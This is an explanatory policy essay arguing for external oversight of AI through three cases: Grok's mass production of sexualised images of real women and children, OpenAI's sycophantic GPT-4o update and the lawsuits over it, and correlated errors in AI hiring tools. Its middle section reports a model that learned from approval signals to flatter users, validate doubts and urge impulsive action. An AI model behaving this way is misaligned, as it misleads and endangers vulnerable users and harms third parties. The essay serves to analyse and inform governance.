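# The case for external oversight of AI risks that compound across deployments or fall on third parties

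## Why a company's own controls can leave some AI risks uncovered

External oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a body outside a company's control, such as a regulator, court, outside auditor or insurer, checks the company's AI systems or imposes consequences for the harm they cause. Companies that build or use AI also have internal controls, the rules, tests, reviews and committees they use to check their own systems. These catch many faults before anyone outside the company hears of them. The case for adding external oversight concerns risks that internal controls tend to miss or that a company has too little reason to reduce. Some of these risks fall on third parties, people who did not build, buy or use the system. Others compound across deployments, the separate settings in which people use an AI system. A single model may have millions of deployments, and the total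 harm grows when one fault repeats across many of them or several systems fail together.

### Harm to people who never used the system

In late December 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking Grok, a chatbot with a public account there, to alter photographs of real women and children by removing clothing, adding bikinis or making poses sexual. Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, then also the owner of X, posted the results publicly. One woman wrote about a picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission." Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They analysed 525,000 of the posts with two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least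 41% of the images, or about 1.8 million, showed women in a sexualised way.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online abuse, reached a higher figure. It judged about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images to be sexualised, including 101 that showed children. From this it estimated a total of just over three million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children. Its definition of sexualised was broad and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group also cautioned that it had not looked at the original photographs or the prompts, or established whether anyone had consented. So neither total is a count of victims or of illegal images. But even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million showed a real woman who had not agreed to it, that would be 180,000 images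 in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material before it closed, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

Avoiding the product could not protect the women in the pictures, and xAI could not lose them as customers. Meanwhile, X's head of product wrote on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though the post did not mention the images.

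X's internal controls are only partly known. Suzanne Vergnolle, a researcher who has studied the case, describes some of them in an opinion article, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Digital Services Act is the EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports under it, and none of them assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The article also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle reads the law as requiring X to include Grok, an interpretation the European Commission had yet to confirm or reject. Even if she is wrong, X chose what its own assessments covered, and the failure occurred in Grok, which it had left out.

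Outside bodies were quick to open investigations but slow to reach results. Ofcom (2026), the United Kingdom's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to the service, as British law requires. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In mid-October, the investigation had only just entered the phase in which Ofcom decides whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The Commission opened its own investigation in January, and in December Vergnolle was still urging it to reach a meaningful result.

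After the outrage over Grok, EU lawmakers also agreed in May on a new ban, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers child sexual abuse material, and also realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity made without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system built to produce such material, or one where it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards to prevent it are missing. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

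That second test matters for general-purpose systems like Grok because it lets someone outside the company decide, as a legal question, whether the company's safeguards are adequate. Still, many of the images in the January counts showed women in swimwear, which a rule about intimate parts and explicit activity may not cover. Enforcement has also barely begun. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another provision before it had enforced the ones it had. However, Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the Digital Services Act binds platforms and search engines, so it can apply to Grok inside X but may not apply to a standalone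 app.

### How companies check themselves

Large companies commonly arrange their internal controls in three "lines of defence". The first line is the operating teams, who build and run a product and are responsible for its risks. For an image-editing tool, these are the engineers who decide which requests the tool refuses. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who set the rules, advise the engineers and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the first two are effective and reports to the board of directors, so that the managers it examines cannot suppress its findings.

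Internal audit dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies and banks (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). Gomez and colleagues sort what internal auditors could examine at an AI developer into three levels: the model's behaviour, the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response), and the decisions of the people who approve a release. AI developers already pay outside specialists to test particular models for dangerous abilities, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone, inside or outside, gives comparable assurance about the company as a whole.

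Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and limit severe risks. A framework typically names the dangerous abilities the company will test for, the level at which each would trigger extra safeguards, and who makes the decisions. Twelve companies published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024.

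*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion was scored from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Total scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. The widest gap between common and best practice was in governance. The scores for board oversight and independent review were as follows.

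| Commitment in the framework | Highest scores | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees AI risk | OpenAI 90%, Naver 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine companies at 10% or below |
| An oversight body beyond the board | Anthropic 75% | Google DeepMind 10%; ten companies at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50% | G42 and Anthropic 25%; seven companies at 0% |
| External audit or outside review | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% | Cohere 25%; Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10% |
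| Freedom for outside evaluators to report without suppression | None | All twelve at 0% |

Some of the high scores are less reassuring than they look. Anthropic's outside review covered whether the company had followed its procedures and expressly excluded whether the results were safe. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, promised annual external audits, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write G42's framework.

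The study scores companies' written frameworks, so a company could score well and break its promises, or score badly despite careful practice. Stelling and colleagues concede this, and add that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored whether a commitment was present but could not judge its quality, so a company could get credit for promising an audit and then hire a weak auditor. Some of the frameworks have since changed, including Anthropic's, which was replaced in February 2026. The scores do show how little outsiders can hold these companies to. Companies can also easily withdraw the promises they make. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders access to certain material.

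Even a perfect score might have made no difference to the Grok images, though. Most of the frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger, mainly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over an AI system. Sexualised pictures of real people are not among them. None of the twelve companies committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed.

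### When a sensible precaution does not pay

A company with good staff may know about a risk and still not address it. Economists explain this with the idea of an externality, a harm that falls on others rather than on the party causing it.

Suppose a company's AI product will cause an expected $10 million of harm, and a $4 million precaution would cut this to $5 million. Counting everyone's losses, the precaution is worth buying because it prevents $5 million of harm for $4 million. But suppose the company bears only a fifth of the harm, through refunds, lost sales and occasional lawsuits, and third parties bear the rest. The precaution would then reduce the company's own expected loss from $2 million to $1 million. The company would be spending $4 million to save $1 million, so it declines.

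More generally, a precaution with cost *C* that reduces expected harm by *H* is worth taking when *C* is less than *H*. A company that bears a share *s* of the harm gains from it only when *C* is less than *s* × *H*. In the example, the company will take any precaution that costs under $1 million and refuse any that costs more, although everything up to $5 million would be worthwhile. The $4 million measure would pay for itself only if the company bore at least four-fifths of the harm. The theory therefore predicts that a company will take the cheap precautions and skip the expensive ones, and that its internal controls will approve this decision even when they work as designed.

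The same arithmetic limits what an outside body should demand. If the precaution cost $6 million, a regulator that required it would destroy $1 million of value. Regulators seldom know a precaution's cost or benefit precisely.

Competition makes the problem worse because a firm that takes the precaution bears a cost its rivals avoid. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. Anthropic paired this with a promise to press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind added a similar allowance for comparing its risks with competitors'. If each company measures itself against the others, one company weakening its safeguards lowers the standard for all of them. With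 its clause, Anthropic comes close to admitting that a single company's controls are not enough.

### One fault in a thousand places

Risk can compound across deployments even when a company pays for all the harm. For example, an AI system might have 1,000 deployments, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, with each failure costing $1 million.

Suppose each of 1,000 deployments has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and each failure causes $1 million of harm. If the faults are independent, about ten deployments fail each year, causing about $10 million of harm. In more than 99 years out of 100, the number of failures is between three and twenty. If all the deployments share one fault, they fail together or not at all. In 99 years out of 100 none fail, and in the remaining year they all do, causing $1 billion of harm. The expected annual loss is $10 million in both cases,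 but the shared fault makes the worst case to plan for about fifty times larger, $1 billion instead of $20 million.

A business that runs just one of these deployments cannot tell whether their faults are independent or shared. It faces a 1% chance of losing $1 million either way, and even thorough internal controls address only its own risk. Experience does not help much either, because a shared fault causes no failures until it appears, whereas independent faults cause regular failures that people can learn from. The developer of the shared model is best placed to notice a shared fault, provided that its customers report what goes wrong.

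Shared faults can also create an externality where there was none. Suppose the company responsible has $100 million and the law makes it pay for all the harm it causes. With independent faults, it pays about $10 million a year, the full cost. With a shared fault, it pays nothing in most years and goes bankrupt in the bad year, leaving $900 million of harm unpaid. Its expected loss is $1 million against an expected harm of $10 million, so a precaution that would be worth $5 million to everyone may look like a waste of money to its managers.

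Actual deployments fall between these extremes. Customers configure the same model differently, and even separate models can make correlated errors. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because one correction reaches every deployment at once. After a single chatbot open to every user raised the flow of images fourteenfold in little more than a week, X's restrictions in January cut it sharply within days.

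### The case for leaving it to companies

Supporters of internal controls can point to the same episode. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 8 January, and in the following week barred all users from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Concern for its reputation can change a company's behavior, and Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI developers often respond to public ratings, particularly where their standing affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Business customers can refuse to buy a product that might embarrass them. Courts and existing statutes already impose liability for many harms.

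These pressures are real, but the Grok case is weak evidence that they work on their own. X imposed its first restriction three days after Ofcom first contacted it and one day before Ofcom's deadline for an explanation. Conger and colleagues reported that governments in India, Malaysia and the United States had also started investigations by 22 January, so nobody can say how much of X's response was due to public anger and how much to official pressure. The fix was also partial, since Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. Concern for reputation, moreover, restrains a company only when outsiders find out about a problem. They could in this case because Grok posted in public, where researchers could count its posts, although Musk had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from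 X. A court dismissed that case, which was under appeal in January. A fault in a hiring tool or a private chat leaves no similar public record. Existing law is itself a form of external oversight when a regulator or court applies it. Vergnolle's complaint about slow enforcement is a strong argument against passing more statutes, but it doesn't justify leaving companies to police themselves.

A stronger objection to external oversight is that insiders know the system best. Gomez and colleagues note that internal auditors are meant to have unrestricted access to company information, which allows deeper and more continuous checking than most outsiders can manage. Wider access to technical secrets also raises the risk of leaks. An outside inspector working from a checklist for two weeks may see less than a junior engineer does. The objection is strong for compounding risks, because the remedy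 is largely better information, and a developer that monitors all its deployments may have more of it than any authority. It is much weaker for harms that fall on third parties. In the first example, even a flawless internal auditor would find that the precaution costs $4 million and saves the company $1 million, so the company would still have no financial reason to take it.

External oversight therefore serves two separate purposes, supplying information that no single company has and changing what a company stands to lose. The main tools divide along the same lines. Incident reporting requires companies to tell an authority about specified harmful or dangerous events, so that someone can see patterns across many deployments. In an audit, someone independent of a system's builders checks the system, or the company's claims about it, against a stated standard. Liability, the legal duty to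 pay for harm, raises the share of the damage that a company bears. In the example, it moves that share from one-fifth towards four-fifths, the level at which the company would buy the precaution on its own initiative.

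## A ChatGPT update that reached hundreds of millions of people

In the last week of April 2025, ChatGPT users all encountered the same fault at about the same time. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, and the new version was far too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within five days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

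The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term user feedback. In a piece also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison found the account relatively thin but thought it more notable that the company had published anything at all. The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and described the training, the tests and the decision to release the update.

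### How the update passed review

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, its engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them in a single model. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, the company scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct and safe, and whether users like it.

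The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a model trained on their approval can therefore learn to exploit its raters' quirks without giving better answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, each of the update's changes had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

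The combined model then generally did well in automated tests of its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also talked to it in what they called "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

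Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but had not yet turned their work into a release test. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The trial users seemed to like the update.

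OpenAI chose to rely on good test results despite the unease of a few experts, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up, so the test was badly suited to catching a model that sought approval too much.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff watched early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

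### Small percentages of a very large number

ChatGPT's users talk to copies of one model, so a change in its training alters the advice they all get, whereas a human adviser who flatters people can mislead only his own clients. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has not said how many of them talked to the faulty version, or for how long. The faulty update is a simple example of compounding risk, though the first correction spread just as widely, overnight.

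The flattery probably did little harm to most of these people, such as those asking for a recipe. It is more dangerous for a person who is losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimated how common such users are. By then ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. The Decoder, a technology news site, used that figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people, shown in the third column below. The last column applies the same rates to April's 500 million users, on the unproven assumption that the rates were similar six months earlier.

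| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million | People, out of 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 750,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 750,000 |

These rates describe the people who use ChatGPT and do not show that the model harmed any of them. Many people are in distress at any time, and some will talk to a chatbot about it whether or not the chatbot affects their condition. The October figures would look the same if a sycophantic model had worsened the condition of one in a hundred of the 350,000, or 3,500 people, as they would if it had worsened nobody's. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different versions of the model or did not use it at all.

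The counts are also rough. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, and the company did not correct for this, false alarms would make up 400,000 of the 560,000.

### The lawsuits over injuries and deaths

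Plaintiffs in a growing number of lawsuits claim that ChatGPT caused harm. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court placed 12 suits against OpenAI under common management (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Of the eight suits described in the petition, five are over deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old, and three are from people who say the chatbot caused their delusions. The plaintiffs say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent through heightened sycophancy, a memory for intimate details and a humanlike manner.

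All eight suits concern GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025. They cover more than the withdrawn update, which was in use for about five days. If the allegations are true, the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI kept were also dangerous.

By late July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, in litigation that could last years, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the coordinated group had reached 33 by 1 December. One of the newer suits is from the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who killed himself after what the family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) describe as three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT.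 Other suits have little to do with flattery. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a claim that the chatbot drew up a schedule for a woman to taper off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

Nearly all these plaintiffs are users or their families, but one case concerns a third party, Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her. A state suit is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal suit by Soelberg's estate is about whether it contributed to his suicide. In April a federal judge let the estate's suit go ahead alongside the state suit, the Daily Journal (2026) reported.

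State governments have sued as well, beginning with Florida in June. On 14 October, eight more filed separate but coordinated suits, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) examined in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections many other AI products lack, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

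At the start of December, the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). One dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, because strict product liability generally does not apply to services. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service" in its filings. In a case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, a federal court in Florida allowed product claims that focused on specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

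### Did the company correct itself?

The April update is a good example for those who trust companies to fix their own mistakes. Staff noticed the fault within days, reduced it the same night and had removed it by Tuesday, without a regulator telling them to. It is hard to imagine a regulator acting as fast, given that Ofcom had still not decided its Grok case after nine months. OpenAI then published embarrassing details, including that it had overruled its own testers. It also had a commercial reason to act, since the people annoyed by the flattery were its customers.

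But OpenAI corrected the fault only after releasing the update, so for several days the public was in effect testing it. The correction was quick because the fault was so easy to see. Willison said the story was big enough that several journalists had contacted him about it. A milder version might have drawn no complaints, particularly because the people most affected by sycophancy may enjoy it. Some evidence suggests that the rollback left a milder problem in place. Clinicians later compared responses to difficult conversations and found that a new version of GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o did. That does not prove that GPT-4o injured anyone, but it suggests that OpenAI had considerable room to improve the model it went back to.

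Outsiders had no say in the release and no access to the test results. They know about the testers' unease because OpenAI chose to mention it in its second account, after leaving it out of the first. The lawsuits may eventually give outsiders access to the records. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to question at least 20 company staff under oath and collect terabytes of documents, but that evidence will come years too late to stop the release.

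On balance, the episode supports relying on self-correction when users notice and dislike a fault, but it is poor evidence for doing so when the fault is subtle or when people enjoy the behaviour that harms them.

### What an outside check would have had to measure

An outside assessor who only repeated OpenAI's tests would have passed the update too. Catching the fault would have required a test for sycophancy. The assessor would have had an obvious reason to ask for one, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. With access to the list of release tests, the assessor could have compared it with the Model Spec and seen, without any new science, that no test covered sycophancy.

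The test would have needed to run the same conversations through the old and new versions and count how often each endorsed a delusion, encouraged a rash decision or inflamed someone's anger. It would have needed to use the finished model, because each change had looked harmless on its own. It should also have included long conversations and the memory feature, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

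Above all, it would have had to examine vulnerable users separately. Suppose the A/B test had 100,000 participants (OpenAI has not given the number). At the October rate, about 70 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Even if the update had made all 70 go from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall approval would have fallen by only 0.07 percentage points, and a slight gain among the other 99,930 would have hidden the drop. A test consisting only of difficult conversations is much more sensitive. If the old version answered 300 out of 1,000 badly and the new one 400, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

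Someone must still decide what counts as a bad answer. Clinicians whom OpenAI later asked to judge responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. An assessor could probably have shown that the April version was worse than its predecessor, but a level of sycophancy at which to forbid a release would have been much harder to defend.

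OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It reserved outside testing for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, so a rule covering only major launches could easily have missed this update. But a rule covering every change would delay improvements and, unless it exempted them, emergency corrections. If OpenAI had needed permission to restore the old model, the sycophantic one would have stayed up longer.

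### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality issues, as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics are good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to the judgement of staff who try out models by hand, announce even subtle updates and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. In October, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

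The October report also compared the new GPT-5 with the version released on 15 August. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated grading found that 92% of the new model's responses met the company's standard, up from 27%. Scores rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to provoke bad responses, so failures would be much rarer in ordinary use. Even so, the August version came out more than three months after the promises made in May, and most of its responses in the mental health test fell short.

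The improvement looks substantial, but OpenAI wrote the standard, designed the tests and recruited the clinicians who helped to judge the responses. The scores measure how closely the model follows the company's idea of a good answer, not whether fewer people were harmed. They also end in 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, but its introduction does not show that the earlier changes worked. The suits in San Francisco are not a good guide either, since they centre on GPT-4o, which was no longer ChatGPT's default by October 2025. OpenAI has cautioned that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable with these. Someone would have to run the same test on models from 2025 and 2026 to find out whether the changes lasted.

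## Hiring software shared by many employers

OpenAI noticed its sycophantic update within days partly because it ran every copy of the model. No company can observe hiring that completely. An employer that screens applicants with software sees only its own applicants, and those it rejects apply elsewhere. If the next employer uses the same software, the same person may fail again for the same reason without either employer knowing. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop.

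Many large employers already use the same vendor's screening software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used software from one vendor, HireVue.

### Ten employers, one mistake

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, and every applicant tries all ten. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they share one tool that gives each applicant a fixed score, an applicant rejected by one employer is rejected by all of them, so one suitable applicant in five is rejected everywhere.

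| | Independent judgments | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections at each employer | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong rejections at all ten together | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Suitable people whom all ten reject | Almost certainly none | 200 |

An employer's internal controls can measure the first row at best, and usually not even that, because the employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done the job. As with the thousand deployments that share one fault, the average harm stays the same and only its distribution changes.

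Even partial overlap in employers' mistakes can do damage. If half of each employer's mistakes come from a fault that all ten share, and the rest are independent, about one suitable applicant in ten is still rejected everywhere. That is roughly a million times the rate under full independence. If nine employers share a tool and one judges independently, the share of suitable applicants rejected everywhere falls from 20% to 4%. Most of that benefit goes to applicants, though, so the employer has little reason to pay for a separate tool.

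### How a better algorithm can worsen hiring

Employers can also lose from sharing an algorithm, even one more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple market in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but the firms see only error-prone rankings. Each firm can use its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of those made by the other firm's recruiters, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

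The proof needs two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's first candidate is better on average than its second. The firm that hires second then gains from using its own independent ranking, because with a shared ranking it can only take the runner-up. The other condition is that a firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, since the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

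If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the recruiters, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own recruiters, because of the first condition. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm does better to use it as well. At some accuracy in between, the tipping point, the two choices are equally good. But a firm using recruiters at that point would do better still if its rival also used recruiters, because of the second condition. So two firms that both use recruiters do better than two that both use the algorithm. This remains true just above the tipping point, but there the algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it and make worse hires on average than if both had used recruiters.

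The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In an example with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired fell by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm's expected result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. A much more accurate algorithm improves hiring even when every firm uses it, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

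Later work has also bounded the damage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) does so for a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Raghavan himself has since criticized the more alarming claims. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites a result that the best achievable outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by choosing freely, and that the gap is usually much smaller. A factor of two would still be a large loss, but the theorem is more useful as a warning about incentives than as an estimate of harm.

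### Different models with the same errors

Employers might avoid the problem by buying from different vendors. This works only if the vendors' products make different mistakes.

Researchers were asking about this before employers could screen applicants with language models. Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* describes Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected for jobs and eventually learned that every firm he had applied to used the same algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study by several of Bommasani's current co-authors, showed that separate systems can reject the same people when they share components such as training data.

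In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer to 60% of these questions on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for guessing.

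Pairs of models agreed more often if they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were similar in size. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Employers who each buy one of the best models available may therefore get less variety than they would expect from different brands. Part of the agreement may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right and a good model is more likely to give them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

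They also had 20 models rate 1,800 résumé-job pairs, and compared the ratings with human ratings where they had them. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. That figure could be too high because the calculation subtracts the same human rating from both models' ratings, so a human misjudgment looks like an error the models share.

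In a simulation with 20 firms, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview when every firm used a randomly chosen model. If each firm had instead picked a quarter of the applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview. Some of the 20% were presumably a poor fit and deserved no interview.

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten newer models, each from a different developer. They gave each model a vacancy and two candidate profiles and asked it to pick one for interview. They varied the name and graduation date on one profile to signal race, gender and age, and ran every version 20 times. They counted a profile as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked it less than half the time.

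The share of profiles rejected by every model was 5.6% for base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 17.3% after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a usable assistant. If each model had independently rejected half the profiles, the share would have been about 1%.

Most of the increase probably reflects better judgment, since the post-trained models followed candidates' qualifications more closely, and weaker candidates should do worse. But these models also excluded 20.1% of profiles whose graduation date suggested an older candidate, compared with 14.5% of those whose date suggested a younger one. Qualifications cannot explain this gap, because the same sets of skills and jobs appeared in both groups. Commercial products may behave differently, because the models tested were small enough to run on a single chip and read structured lists of job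 titles and skills instead of full résumés.

### What happened to real applicants

The best evidence from actual hiring comes from pymetrics, a vendor that gave Bommasani and colleagues records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, a model compares their play with that of the employer's current staff to decide whether to recommend them. Employers rarely consider anyone without a recommendation. The vendor stores the results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so a bad session can also hurt an applicant's chances with other employers. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model.

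Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The average position rejected 41.8% of applicants. If decisions were independent at that rate, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and roughly one in 6,000 from all ten. The 4% figure represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. But the share of people rejected everywhere was higher than expected by chance at every number of applications, including two, where there were 368,000 applicants.

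These records cannot show how many of the rejections were mistakes, because Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, and an applicant unsuited to four jobs should be rejected from all four. They compared the records with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to matched what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the extra overlap at pymetrics may be peculiar to centralised screening. However, the experiment is a poor guide to how often human recruiters reject the same real people, because the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, which left few weak candidates for employers to agree on.

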